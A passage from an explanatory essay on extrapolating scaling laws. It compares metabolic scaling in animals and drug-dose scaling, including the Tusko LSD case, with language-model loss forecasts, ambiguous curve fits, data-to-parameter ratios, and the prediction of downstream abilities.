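γ was 0.325 for a collection of simple stories, so doubling the usable context removes about 20 per cent of the avoidable uncertainty, and 0.265 for Wikipedia articles. The researchers then trained two kinds of language model from scratch on different amounts of each text, and the slopes of the loss curves closely matched the predictions. The theory also predicts that the curves for different context lengths will coincide after rescaling, and they approximately did.

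This is much stronger evidence than a good fit, but it has limits. The researchers could not measure γ by counting, because long sequences of words almost never recur, so they estimated it from the errors of trained models. The theory covers only the case where data are the bottleneck, and it assumes that a model quickly learns to use whatever context is within reach, which the researchers expect to fail for shallow networks. The tests also used text datasets that are small by current standards.

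The predicted law should end when the usable context reaches the longest input the model can accept, or when β or γ changes at longer distances. Extending the loss curve therefore means assuming that these two properties of the text stay the same beyond the distances measured. That is still an extrapolation, but β at least can be checked without training a larger model, just by counting pairs of tokens in a larger sample of text.

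### Explanation, prediction and discovery

The philosopher Jani Raerinne doubts that we should rely this heavily on biological scaling laws. In *Explanatory, Predictive, and Heuristic Roles of Allometries and Scaling Relationships*, Raerinne (2013) argues that they often succeed as heuristics, by bringing out patterns in data, rather than by predicting accurately or explaining well. On this view, finding a pattern that needs explaining is itself a valuable result.

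The history of Kleiber's law fits this description. The line predicted the metabolic rates of shrews and bacteria poorly, but biologists discovered the curvature in mammals and the differences between groups by looking at departures from it. Clarke takes a similar view of the network theory, which ecologists have mostly used to explore what follows from the general tendency, in subjects ranging from migration to the energy needs of extinct animals. Kaplan's exponent was useful in a similar way, because researchers discovered the effects of embedding parameters and warm-up while trying to explain why it was wrong.

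The best reply is that developers can predict the loss of a somewhat larger training run while theorists still disagree about what causes the power law, because developers can control their models in ways that biologists can't control mammals. Raerinne's view is therefore more convincing for metabolic rates across species than for the loss of models trained with one recipe.

Even a theory whose exponent is slightly wrong can help with extrapolation by identifying what to check first. The network theory gives no reason to expect an exponent of three-quarters in animals without a circulatory system, and jellyfish do scale differently. For language models, the theory of quanta points to the supply of unique text as something to check, and the theory from Cagnetta's team points to context length. None of these theories justifies extending a power law indefinitely, but if one of these conditions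 is about to change, a developer has a reason to distrust the fitted line before paying for the larger run.

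## Extrapolation: how predictions outside the fitted range turn out

Predictions from a power law become less accurate the further they are from the fitted range, even if the mechanism behind the law never changes. Part of the error comes from the formula's constants and part from its form.

### How error grows with distance

If a fitted exponent is too high by δ but the line is correct at the upper edge of the fitted range, the prediction at r times that scale is too high by a factor of r^δ.

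| Error in the exponent | 10 times beyond | 1,000 times beyond | 1,000,000 times beyond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2% | 7% | 15% |
| 0.05 | 12% | 41% | 100% |
| 0.10 | 26% | 100% | 298% |

The error is usually larger than this because a fitted line pivots around the middle of the data, not around the edge. For a straight line fitted to n points with independent errors of standard deviation σ, the standard error of the predicted log y is

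σ·√(1/n + (u − ū)²/Σ(uᵢ − ū)²)

where u is log x and ū is its average in the data. Far from the data, the second term dominates, and the uncertainty in log y grows in proportion to the distance from ū. If a scaling ladder covers two factors of ten evenly, a prediction three factors of ten above its top is four factors of ten from its centre. An exponent that is too high by 0.05 then makes the prediction 58 per cent too high, not 41.

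For language models, the exponent applies only to the loss above the irreducible loss, so forecasts of total loss look more accurate than they are. Under the refitted Chinchilla constants, only 0.16 of Chinchilla's loss of 1.97 is above the irreducible loss, and this excess falls roughly as C^−0.178, where C is compute. If a forecaster used an exponent of 0.128 instead, the predicted excess after a thousandfold increase in compute would be 41 per cent too high, but the predicted total loss would be only 1 per cent too high. The model would reach that predicted loss with about a seventh of the forecast compute.

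### Errors in the constants and in the formula

Researchers can estimate the uncertainty in the constants by refitting the formula to different subsets of the runs, and they can reduce that uncertainty by training more models, but neither step corrects a formula with the wrong shape.

Data from Videau and colleagues show the difference. They trained a grid of 134 language models with up to 4.9 billion parameters and fitted several formulas five times each, to different subsets of the grid. They then tested the formulas on three larger models, each using about ten times the compute of any run in the grid. The table gives the average error in loss and, for the large models, the standard deviation across the five fits.

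| Formula | Error inside the fitted range | Error on the three large models |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 0.81% | 5.17% ± 0.28 |
| Farseer, a formula with more parameters | 1.66% | 3.98% ± 1.25 |
| Skaling, their own formula | 0.33% | 0.70% ± 0.39 |

The five Chinchilla fits agreed closely, but all were wrong by about 5 per cent. Anyone who judged the forecast by how little it changed between refits would have been far too confident. Skaling's advantage in these tests may not hold elsewhere. On a second, larger set of runs, its error on the models furthest outside the fitted range was 2.31 per cent, compared with 2.46 per cent for the Chinchilla formula.

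### The elephant and the dose of LSD

Biologists and doctors have sometimes acted on a scaled prediction before anyone could test it. In 1962 the psychiatrists Louis West and Chester Pierce, working with the director of the Oklahoma City Zoo, injected an elephant called Tusko with 297 milligrams of LSD. They wanted to see whether the drug would cause musth, a natural period of aggression in male elephants. Tusko had a severe seizure. The doctors then gave him an antipsychotic and a barbiturate, and he died an hour and 40 minutes after the injection (Guinness World Records, *The tragic tale of the elephant given world's largest LSD dose*, 2023).

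The dose was 0.1 milligrams per kilogram. Illinois Science Council's *LSD and the elephant* calls it an educated guess, based on the idea that animals need more LSD than people for a similar effect. The physiologist Knut Schmidt-Nielsen later pointed out that scaling up a cat's dose in proportion to body mass gives the same figure. He calculated, in a passage quoted by Healthcare Economist, that scaling by metabolic rate would have given a total dose of 80 milligrams. He noted that cats tolerate LSD unusually well, so humans might be a better starting point. Erowid's *LSD Related Death of an Elephant* gives the doses that follow from a human dose of 0.2 milligrams.

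| Starting point | Scaled by | Dose for Tusko |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | Body mass | 297 mg |
| Cat | Metabolic rate | 80 mg |
| Human | Body mass | about 9 mg |
| Human | Metabolic rate | 3.9 mg |
| Human | Brain size | 0.64 mg |

Life Lines' *Time machine do horses produce more heat per day than humans* (2025) presents the case as an example of why doses should take account of metabolic rate and not just body mass. That criticism is fair, but the larger error came from a difference between species that no exponent could have corrected. Scaling the cat's dose by metabolic rate instead of mass cuts the result by a factor of about four, while starting from a human instead of a cat cuts it by a factor of about 33. The choice of exponent also matters less than the choice of species. Applied to the cat's dose, an exponent of three-quarters gives about 51 milligrams and two-thirds gives about 28,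 both several times the largest dose scaled from humans.

It is also uncertain whether the LSD alone killed Tusko. Some researchers blamed its combination with the drugs he received during the seizure. West and Pierce concluded that elephants are highly sensitive to LSD, but *LSD-induced effects in elephants* (Siegel, 1984) reported that two elephants survived doses of up to 0.10 milligrams per kilogram, the same as Tusko's. Three animals are too few to establish a lethal dose, but the survival of the other two makes Tusko's death weaker evidence against scaling by mass than popular accounts suggest.

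### First doses of new drugs in humans

Drug developers make a similar extrapolation when they first give a new compound to people. In its 2005 guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration recommends starting from the highest dose that caused no harmful effects in animals and scaling it by body surface area. The total dose then grows roughly as the 0.67 power of body mass, and the dose per kilogram falls as the 0.33 power. If 150-gram rats tolerate 50 milligrams per kilogram, the equivalent for a 60-kilogram person is about 7 milligrams per kilogram. Developers then divide by a safety factor, normally ten, so the first trial would start at no more than about 0.7 milligrams per kilogram.

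Changing the exponent from two-thirds to three-quarters only doubles the dose predicted for a 60-kilogram person from a 20-gram mouse. The rest of the tenfold safety factor allows for differences between species that body size cannot predict. A factor of ten would not have covered the difference between cats and humans in their response to LSD. To guard against this problem, the guidance also calls for using the most sensitive animal species unless there is evidence that another is more relevant. Developers then raise the dose in steps, so they rely on the extrapolation only until they have measurements from people.

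### Equally good fits with different forecasts

A developer who fits a scaling law usually reports one curve. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Bruno Mlodozeniec and Spencer Frei investigated how many other curves fit the same runs equally well. They used four published scaling ladders with 81 to 149 runs each: the Chinchilla runs, Meta's Llama 3 runs, an Apple ladder, and Delphi, an open set of models from the Marin project.

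The standard procedure fits the five constants of the Chinchilla formula by minimising an average error that limits the influence of outliers. A program starts from many guesses, improves each one until no small change helps, and keeps the best result. Mlodozeniec and Frei ran this procedure from 3,125 starting points for each ladder and recorded the error of the resulting fit. They then searched for other constants that fitted at least as well but gave the highest or lowest predicted loss at 300 times the compute of the largest run, assuming 20 tokens per parameter.

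The two extreme curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the ladder, in the compute needed to reach a given loss. A developer could therefore follow the usual procedure correctly and still get a compute forecast that was wrong by one or two orders of magnitude, with no sign of the error in the quality of the fit.

This happens because a change in one constant can offset a change in another. A formula with a high floor and a steep exponent can trace almost the same curve as one with a low floor and a shallow exponent. An invented example is the pair 1.8 + 1.2·x^−0.15 and 1.6 + 1.4·x^−0.1166, where x is compute relative to the smallest run.

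| x | Floor of 1.8 | Floor of 1.6 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.0% |
| 10 | 2.65 | 2.67 | 0.8% |
| 100 | 2.40 | 2.42 | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 2.23 | 2.23 | 0.0% |
| 300,000 | 1.98 | 1.92 | 3.0% |

If the runs cover x from 1 to 1,000, the two formulas' predictions differ by less than 1 per cent throughout the fitted range. At 300 times the largest run, they differ by 3 per cent. The second formula predicts a loss of 1.92 there. The first predicts that loss only with 14 times as much compute, and it doesn't predict a loss of 1.75 for any amount of compute.

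Part of the range that Mlodozeniec and Frei found comes from poor optimisation, which more computing could fix. The standard fits had errors 2 to 180 per cent above the lowest achievable error, so many different curves could fit the data equally well. Using more starting points usually narrowed the range, but not always. For Llama 3, a grid of 32 starting points found a better fit than one of 3,125.

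A second experiment shows that the ambiguity remains even when the optimisation is nearly perfect. The researchers generated ten artificial loss values with 2 per cent noise, for compute between 10^17 and 10^21 operations, and fitted a power law with a floor to them. Two fits had errors within 0.12 per cent of each other, and the better one was provably within 0.02 per cent of the best possible. At 300 times the largest run, the two fits' forecasts differed by a factor of about 75 in compute.

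### Bounding the range of predictions

To find every good fit instead of one, Mlodozeniec and Frei used a method called branch and bound, which rules out whole regions of possible constants at once. They first rewrote the scaling law as

L = E + Σ Cᵢ·rᵢ^(sᵢ)

There is one term for each input, such as parameters or tokens. Cᵢ is the size of that penalty at the smallest scale in the data, rᵢ is e^(−αᵢ), where αᵢ is the exponent, and sᵢ is the natural logarithm of the input divided by its smallest value. Because sᵢ is never negative in the data, raising any of the constants raises the predicted loss of every run or leaves it unchanged. The method uses this property as follows:

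1. Take a box of possible constants, with a lowest and highest value for each. The lowest values together give the lowest prediction for every run, and the highest values give the highest.
2. Compare this range of predictions with each measured loss. If the measurement lies outside the range, every fit in the box must have at least that much error on that run.
3. Average these unavoidable errors over the runs. If the average exceeds the error of the best fit found so far, discard the box. Otherwise, split it in two and repeat.
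4. Stop when the best fit is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest error that any remaining box could contain.

A similar search gives the range of forecasts. The program starts with the boxes that allow the highest loss at the target scale, discards those that cannot fit the data within the tolerance, and continues until it reaches a box in which every fit is within the tolerance. It then repeats the search for the lowest loss. Every fit within the tolerance is guaranteed to give a forecast between the two results.

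For the artificial data, the guaranteed range for all fits within 1 per cent of the best was 0.120 to 0.239, and finding each end took less than a minute. For the five-constant Chinchilla formula, guaranteeing a range at the necessary tolerance required more computing power than the researchers had available. The factors of 14 to 146 therefore come from an ordinary search, which can miss extreme fits, so the true ranges are at least this wide.

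The range is narrower than a conventional confidence interval would be. With ten noisy points, a fit 1 per cent worse than the best is statistically indistinguishable from it, so a confidence interval would include more fits.

In the artificial example, the guaranteed range correctly bounds the error in the fitted constants but leaves out the larger error from the choice of formula. The researchers generated the data from a broken power law with no floor, whose exponent changes from 0.47 to 0.33 at about 1.7 × 10^18 operations. Extended to the target scale, this power law gives a true loss of about 0.045, well below the guaranteed range. The prediction was too high because the fitted formula represented the flattening after the break as the approach to a floor.

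### Why the ratio of tokens to parameters must vary

The design of a ladder can make the ambiguity worse. Many developers train every model on a ladder with the same number of tokens per parameter, often 20, because that is close to compute-optimal. If D = kN for every run, the Chinchilla formula becomes

L = E + A·N^−α + B·k^−β·N^−β

The exponents α and β are usually close, so as models grow, the two penalties shrink at nearly the same rate. If the exponents are equal, the data determine only the sum A + B·k^−α. For example, if both are 0.35, then at 20 tokens per parameter, A = 480 and B = 2,000 give the same losses as A = 830 and B = 1,000 at every model size, so more runs at that ratio would not show which pair is right. At 200 tokens per parameter, the second pair predicts an excess loss 24 per cent higher than the first.

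Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, proved that the problem, as measured by the condition number, grows as the inverse square of the gap between the exponents. The condition number compares how well the data determine the best- and worst-determined combinations of A and B. For their model sizes, a single ratio of tokens to parameters, and exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, it is between 1,000 and 10,000. They treat 100 as an acceptable target.

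They then trained models with 5 to 77 million parameters on five collections of text and compared two designs. One used 12 fixed ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter. The other combined ten model sizes with 12 amounts of data, so the ratio varied much more widely. They fitted four scaling formulas to the results of each design and tested the fits on the same larger runs.

The grid gave the better predictions in 97.3 per cent of 1,500 comparisons and cut the average error on held-out runs from 0.237 to 0.156. Within the fitted range, the fixed ratios fit better, with an average R² of 0.985 compared with 0.953 for the grid, because runs that differ in fewer ways are easier to fit.

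The two designs also implied very different optimal model sizes. For one set of runs on Wikipedia text, the optimal size grew with compute C as C^0.36 under the fixed ratios and as C^0.68 under the grid. With 1,000 times more compute, the optimal model would be 12 times larger under the first exponent and 110 times larger under the second. The grid's exponent may be wrong, because that fit put the irreducible loss at zero, which is implausible for text.

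The figure of 97.3 per cent overstates how much other developers would gain. The 1,500 comparisons are far from independent because they reuse the same training runs with different starting points for the fit. The grid also had an advantage in the test, because about half of the held-out design lay outside the range of ratios that the other design covered. On held-out runs close to the fixed ratios, the grid won 72 per cent of the time. When Kricheli and colleagues repeated the comparison with subsets of runs from ten public releases, which include much larger models, the more varied subsets won only about half the time.

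The mathematical argument does not depend on these experiments, but it applies only to some questions. A ladder with a single ratio of tokens to parameters can still be used to forecast the loss of a larger model trained at that ratio, because the combined penalty is well determined. It cannot be used to decide how to divide compute between parameters and tokens, or to predict the loss of a small model trained for an unusually long time. For these tasks, Kricheli's team recommends two widely separated ratios, such as 20 and 400 tokens per parameter, with half of the runs at each. The team checked 24 published designs, and 13 failed its test for sufficient variety. The original Chinchilla runs passed because their ratios ranged from 0.04 to 341.

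The choice of formula also matters more when the ratio of data to model size varies. Using about a fifth of the compute of their full grid, Videau's team trained small models on many different amounts of data, and models of many sizes on little data. When fitted to these runs, their own formula had an error of 1.15 per cent on the three large models. The Chinchilla formula's error was 14.6 per cent, almost three times its error with the full grid. That formula treats the benefit of more data as independent of model size, which causes little error in the middle of the grid but a large error when extrapolating from its edges.

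### Forecasts that succeeded

Developers have nevertheless made accurate forecasts far outside the fitted range. The best-known is OpenAI's for GPT-4, released in 2023. According to Lockwood, OpenAI predicted the model's performance from experiments with 0.1 per cent of its training compute, a thousandfold extrapolation. OpenAI extrapolated further when it predicted GPT-4's loss on a collection of computer code. It fitted a power law with a floor to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It published a graph in which the final loss lies on the predicted curve, but did not report the prediction error as a number.

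The Delphi models provide a more precise test. According to the model card for Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the team registered its forecast before training the largest model, which has 25 billion parameters and used 10^23 operations. The final loss was within 0.2 per cent of the forecast, at about 300 times the compute of the largest run used in the fit. Because the team published the forecast in advance, it could not adjust the formula afterwards or leave out a failure.

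The training recipe probably contributed to this success. Kaplan's team kept several settings the same for runs of different sizes, which distorted their exponent. Delphi's recipe changes the settings by rule, and one of its corrections halves the learning rate for every tenfold increase in training tokens. This made the smaller runs a better basis for predicting the largest one.

Delphi is also one of the four ladders for which Mlodozeniec and Frei found that equally good fits, extrapolated the same distance, differ at least 14-fold in compute. An error of 0.2 per cent in loss at Chinchilla's scale is equivalent to about 15 per cent in compute by the refitted Chinchilla constants, so Delphi's forecast was accurate by either measure. The two results are compatible because an accurate forecast does not show that the smaller runs were enough to rule out other fits. Fits with five free constants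 could have matched those runs and given a much worse forecast.

Forecasts have also succeeded outside language. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict how a scene changes when a robot arm moves. The models predict numerical features of the next camera images, and the loss is the average difference from the true features over nine steps. They fitted four formulas to models with 22 million to 2 billion parameters and tested the formulas on models with 4 and 8 billion, an extrapolation of fourfold in model size and probably less than tenfold in compute. The table gives the average errors in thousandths. For comparison, the loss for the largest run is about 0.22 for real robots and 0.18 in simulation.

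| Formula | Real robot | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Power law with a floor | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| Power law with a floor and a changing exponent | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Broken power law with one break | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Unified law with one break | 1.4 | 5.7 |

The second formula is L = E + A·C^(α − γ·ln C), and its errors are about 0.3 and 0.8 per cent of the loss. Zholus and colleagues chose it because it predicted the larger models best, so those models are no longer an independent test of it. Even the least accurate formula was off by only about 3 per cent, so the prediction that loss would keep falling smoothly did not depend on the choice of formula.

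The estimate of how much further the loss can fall depends on the formula. In simulation, the ordinary power law puts the lowest reachable loss, or floor, at 0.075, which would leave more than half of the current loss to remove. The chosen formula puts it at 0.171, which would leave less than a tenth. The researchers conclude from the higher figure that their models are close to saturation with the current training method and data. They also found that training on longer predictions in the final phase lowered the fitted floor, so the floor does not depend on the data alone.

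The chosen formula has a turning point, like the quadratic for mammals. It is at about 10^18 operations, only 10 to 20 times below the smallest runs. Extending the formula far is therefore risky, even though it did well at predicting models four times larger.

### Held-out runs, several formulas and intervals

The formula that fits the small models best can predict the large ones worst, as in Zhao and Ren's test on Pythia. Developers should therefore keep their largest runs out of the fit and use them to compare formulas. Kolokotrones and colleagues compared formulas this way, with the orca and the elephant as the held-out animals.

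Such a test should extrapolate as far as the real forecast does. If the planned run is 100 times larger than anything on the ladder, a formula that predicts a run with four times the compute of the largest fitted run has passed only a weak test. Testing at the full distance leaves less of the ladder for fitting. A ladder that spans a factor of 1,000 in compute can test a hundredfold extrapolation only if the formula is fitted to the lowest factor of ten. If the developer also uses the held-out runs to choose the formula, measuring its error fairly requires another, larger run. The robot study, for example, could have used its 4-billion-parameter models to choose the formula and its 8-billion-parameter models to test it.

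Several formulas usually pass, and a forecast should then cover the predictions of each one across the range of constants that fit about equally well. An interval from one formula is not enough, as the artificial data of Mlodozeniec and Frei show. Stating the interval in compute as well as loss makes its practical meaning clearer, since a 3 per cent difference in loss can correspond to a 14-fold difference in compute.

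If the two ends of the interval would lead to different decisions, one more run may help more than further analysis. In the invented example with two floors, the two predictions differ by 1.1 per cent at ten times the top of the ladder and by 2.4 per cent at 100 times. A run at ten times would use a thirtieth of the compute of the run at 300 times.

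## From training loss to useful abilities

Most of the successful forecasts described so far predicted loss. Developers and safety planners usually care about something else, such as whether the next model can solve a certain kind of problem. Loss then serves as a proxy, a quantity that scales regularly and stands in for the one they care about. If C is scale, y = f(C) is the proxy, and z = g(y) is the quantity of interest, the forecast is z = g(f(C)). Both f and g have to hold outside the fitted range, and g must not change as C grows.

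### Resting and daily energy use

Resting metabolic rate is often a proxy too, in this case for daily energy use. An animal's food needs in the wild depend on its daily energy use, which Clarke puts at typically two to four times the resting rate. One could therefore estimate daily use by measuring the resting rate and multiplying by three.

A fixed multiple of the resting rate fails to predict daily energy use across body sizes because the two rates have different exponents. In mammals above 150 grams, the exponent is 0.75 for resting and 0.82 for daily energy use, so the ratio of daily to resting use grows as M^0.07, where M is body mass. A multiple that is right for a one-kilogram mammal is 38 per cent too low for a one-tonne mammal. In reptiles, whose exponents are 0.76 and 0.89, the same thousandfold increase in mass makes the estimate 59 per cent too low. In birds, the two exponents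 are so close that the difference may be sampling error.

Resting rate can still serve as a proxy for daily energy use with a better conversion. Dividing the field exponent by the resting exponent shows that daily energy use grows as the 1.09 power of the resting rate in these mammals and as the 1.17 power in reptiles, so each group needs its own g. Part of the difference between the field and resting exponents may come from the analysis, because Clarke could adjust only the resting rates for body temperature. Field rates are also what Clarke calls "proxies for a proxy", because researchers infer them from carbon dioxide production or heart rate, which stand in for oxygen use, which in turn stands in for metabolism.

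Predictions become less reliable for quantities further from metabolism. Clarke judges that metabolic theory has had mixed success when extended to growth, life history and the formation of new species. In data on eukaryotes from Hatton's team, a thousandfold increase in mass multiplies metabolic rate by about 760 but maximum growth by only about 170, so metabolic rate is a poor guide to growth across such different organisms.

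### From compute to loss to test scores

The usual forecast of a language model's abilities has two steps. The first predicts loss from compute with a scaling law. The second converts loss L into a score on a downstream task, often with a logistic curve:

score = b + a/(1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here b is the score from guessing, a + b is the highest possible score, L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between the two, and k sets how steeply the score rises as loss falls.

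An error in the predicted loss changes the predicted score by roughly that error times the slope of the curve, so it matters most where the ability is improving fastest. On a hypothetical four-choice test with b = 0.25, a = 0.75, L₀ = 2.0 and k = 10, a loss forecast that is wrong by 0.02, or about 1 per cent, shifts the predicted score by about four percentage points at a loss of 2.0 but by only 0.3 points at a loss of 2.4.

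The conversion curve can be wrong too. Suppose the small models have losses between 2.4 and 2.2, and the developer doesn't know whether perfect scores are possible. The second curve in the table has a ceiling of 60 per cent, perhaps because many of the questions are badly written. Its other constants are chosen to match the first curve over this range of losses.

| Loss | Score if the ceiling is 100% | Score if the ceiling is 60% |
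|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 26.3% | 26.3% |
| 2.3 | 28.6% | 28.7% |
| 2.2 | 33.9% | 33.9% |
| 2.0 | 62.5% | 51.1% |
| 1.8 | 91.1% | 58.7% |

No realistic test could use the small models' scores to tell which curve is correct. If the true ceiling is 60 per cent and the next model reaches a loss of 2.0, it will score 51 per cent. A developer who used the other curve and also predicted a loss 0.02 too low would forecast 66 per cent. The two errors would partly cancel if they went in opposite directions, but they may not.

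Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, compared this method with a direct one. They ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and fitted a law that skips the loss:

−ln Q = A/C^α

Q is the test score, rescaled so that guessing scores zero. Both methods were fitted to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 operations and used to predict runs up to 6.7 times larger. The direct law had an average relative error of 2.0 per cent, compared with 6.4 and 6.7 per cent for two versions of the two-step method. The two-step method was less accurate even though loss and similar proxies had accounted for more than 95 per cent of the variation in test scores.

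The researchers blame errors that compound from one step to the next. That is probably part of the explanation, but their two-step formulas also fitted the smaller runs less well on average, so a better conversion curve might have narrowed the gap. The direct law, however, can't forecast an ability that none of the small models has, because the researchers fitted it only to runs that scored at least five percentage points above guessing.

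### How often scores follow a simple trend

These results come from tests on which scores rise fairly smoothly. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) asked how common such tests are by re-examining 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Samir Gadre and colleagues. That study had proposed that task performance is a linear function of e^(cL), where L is the loss on a chosen validation text and c is a constant.

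They plotted each task's scores against loss and sorted the curves into six shapes. Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39 per cent) improved smoothly and stayed close to the proposed line. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, scattered widely, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose steeply.

The figure of 39 per cent is approximate because the researchers give no numerical cut-off for a close fit, and another team might sort some curves differently. The steeply rising curves follow a logistic shape, which a forecaster could extrapolate with enough data from the rising part. Some of the tasks might also show a clear trend over a wider range of models. But the tasks include widely used tests, so a forecaster can't assume that performance on a new test will follow a predictable trend.

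The choice of validation text also mattered. Researchers compared models trained on two collections of web-derived text, C4 and RedPajama, using HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a passage. When they measured loss on C4, both groups of models followed the same curve. When they measured it on computer code, the C4 models appeared far better at any given loss. On CoQA, which asks questions about a passage, changing the validation text reversed which training collection looked better. Changing the validation text leaves the models and their test scores the same and only moves each model's point sideways on the plot, but the apparent law changes if one group moves further than the other.

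Lourie and colleagues then compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used. On one common-sense test, scores rose and fell with scale in one group's results but followed a clean trend in the other's. The groups had used different model designs, question formats and numbers of answer choices. On a yes-or-no test, one set of results showed no trend because the models covered too narrow a range of loss. A trend can be missing simply because the sample is too narrow, just as Kleiber's data on five small animals could not rule out either exponent.

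### Sudden jumps and the choice of metric

The curves that stay flat and then rise are the most worrying for forecasters. Jason Wei and colleagues collected examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) and called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. By this definition, extrapolating the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers.

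Suppose a task has n steps and a model scores only if it gets every step right. If it gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, its expected score is p^n. In the table, the error rate per step halves with every tenfold increase in compute, which is an exact power law with exponent −0.30.

| Compute | Accuracy per step | Score on 20 steps | Score on 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
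| 1 | 60% | 0.004% | under 0.001% |
| 10 | 80% | 1.2% | under 0.001% |
| 100 | 90% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 60% | 8% |
| 100,000 | 98.75% | 78% | 28% |

Someone who scored only whole answers on the 100-step task would see almost no correct answers from the first four models and then a rapid rise, even though the skill improved steadily. Quanta Magazine describes a real case in which a sudden jump became a gradual improvement when the three researchers scored addition problems by how many digits were correct.

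If scoring is the only cause of a jump, a forecaster can extrapolate the accuracy per step, p, and then calculate the score on n steps as p^n. When errors are rare, −ln(p^n) is close to n(1 − p), so it falls with the same exponent as the error per step. Krajewski's team fitted a direct law of this form, and this may be one reason it works, though they offer no mechanism. However, the calculation magnifies errors in the forecast. If the true accuracy per step is 95 per cent and the forecast is 96, the predicted score on 100 steps is 1.7 per cent instead of 0.6.

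The formula p^n, which gives the chance of completing n steps with accuracy p at each step, also depends on assumptions that don't hold for real models. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses it to show that a small gain in accuracy per step can greatly extend the tasks a model can finish. A model with 99 per cent accuracy has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and with 99.5 per cent, 138. But the paper's experiments showed that accuracy per step does not stay constant over a long task, and that models may correct their own mistakes. As a result, p^n can be too high if accuracy falls during the task, or too low if the model corrects its mistakes.

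The jump still matters even when a smoother metric shows gradual improvement. A program with one wrong line in 100 may be useless to the person who asked for it. To be useful in practice, the smoother metric has to help predict when whole answers will start to be correct.

Other experiments found jumps that remained when the metric changed. Wei's team had already rescored three tasks with metrics that give partial credit and still found the jumps. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examined checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions. It measured accuracy, the probability given to the correct answer, and the Brier score, a continuous measure of the error in the predicted probabilities. All three began to improve only after the training loss had fallen below a certain threshold.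 If that is right, the relationship between loss and ability itself has a break, and models whose loss is still above the threshold give little information about ability below it.

Chance differences between training runs are a separate problem. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained networks to add numbers, varying only the random seed, which sets the network's starting values, among other things. It tested them on longer numbers and recorded the largest loss on any token of the answer, a measure with no pass mark. The results still fell into two clusters. As scale increases, more runs can land in the better cluster, so the average may rise smoothly even though individual runs either succeed or fail. A developer who can do only one large run needs to know the chance of success, because even an accurate forecast of the average score may match neither likely outcome.

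### When loss does track ability

Models with the same loss often have the same abilities, provided that they learned from the same data. The best evidence is from Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, who compared more than 6,000 checkpoints. For each model they measured the loss on general text and the loss on the correct answers to test questions, and found that the two were related by

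L_test = K·(L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

E_text and E_test are the irreducible losses, and K and κ are fitted constants. The researchers then changed one part of the training at a time. Changing the training data moved the whole curve, but model size, context length and the optimiser settings they tried made almost no difference to it. The tokeniser and architecture mostly made almost no difference either, even though the researchers compared transformers such as Llama with Mamba, which processes text very differently.

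The table shows their results for models of about 420 million parameters, each trained on about eight billion tokens. The losses in both columns are averages over several texts or tests.

| Training data | Architecture | Loss on general text | Loss on test answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| The Pile (mixed sources) | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |
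| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| C4 (general web pages) | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |

The models trained on the Pile predicted general text best but were much worse on the test answers than the models trained on educational pages. Anyone who ranked the training data by loss on general text would have chosen the wrong set for these tests. Similarly, mammals and reptiles each have a regular conversion from resting metabolic rate to daily energy use, but the conversion differs between the two groups.

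This study measured the loss on correct answers rather than accuracy. One Mamba model's loss on the answers to a set of science questions followed the fitted curve closely, but its accuracy was never better than chance. A lower loss on the correct answer doesn't improve accuracy if the model still assigns a higher probability to a wrong one.

Smaller studies extend the result to task scores. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) trained models with 14 to 600 million parameters, either repeating the same text or adding paraphrases of it. On every task, the models' scores fell on a single curve when plotted against loss. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained models on chess games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. For a given amount of reinforcement learning compute, a model's loss before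 reinforcement learning predicted its performance afterward. The same pattern held in a mathematics model with one billion parameters. Loss may therefore remain a useful proxy for performance after reinforcement learning, at least when every model gets the same later training.

One exception involves weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models of the same size and design, trained on the same amount of data. With a weight decay of 0.1, the loss was 2.609. Raising weight decay to 0.3 and 1.0 increased the loss to 2.621 and 2.706, but those two models did noticeably better on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task. Mayilvahanan's team had found that weight decay didn't matter, but they tried only 0.033 and 0.1 and didn't fine-tune the models before testing them.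 Loss is therefore a less reliable guide to ability for models that will be trained further, as most commercial language models are.

### Forecasts that use more than the average loss

If average loss discards useful information, a forecaster could use more detailed measurements. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, replaced the logistic curve with a small neural network. Its inputs are a model's scores so far and the probability the model assigns to each of 256,000 tokens of text. They trained it on 144 public training runs, each scored on 66 tasks. Given the first 20 per cent of a new run, the network predicted later scores with an average error of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic laws.

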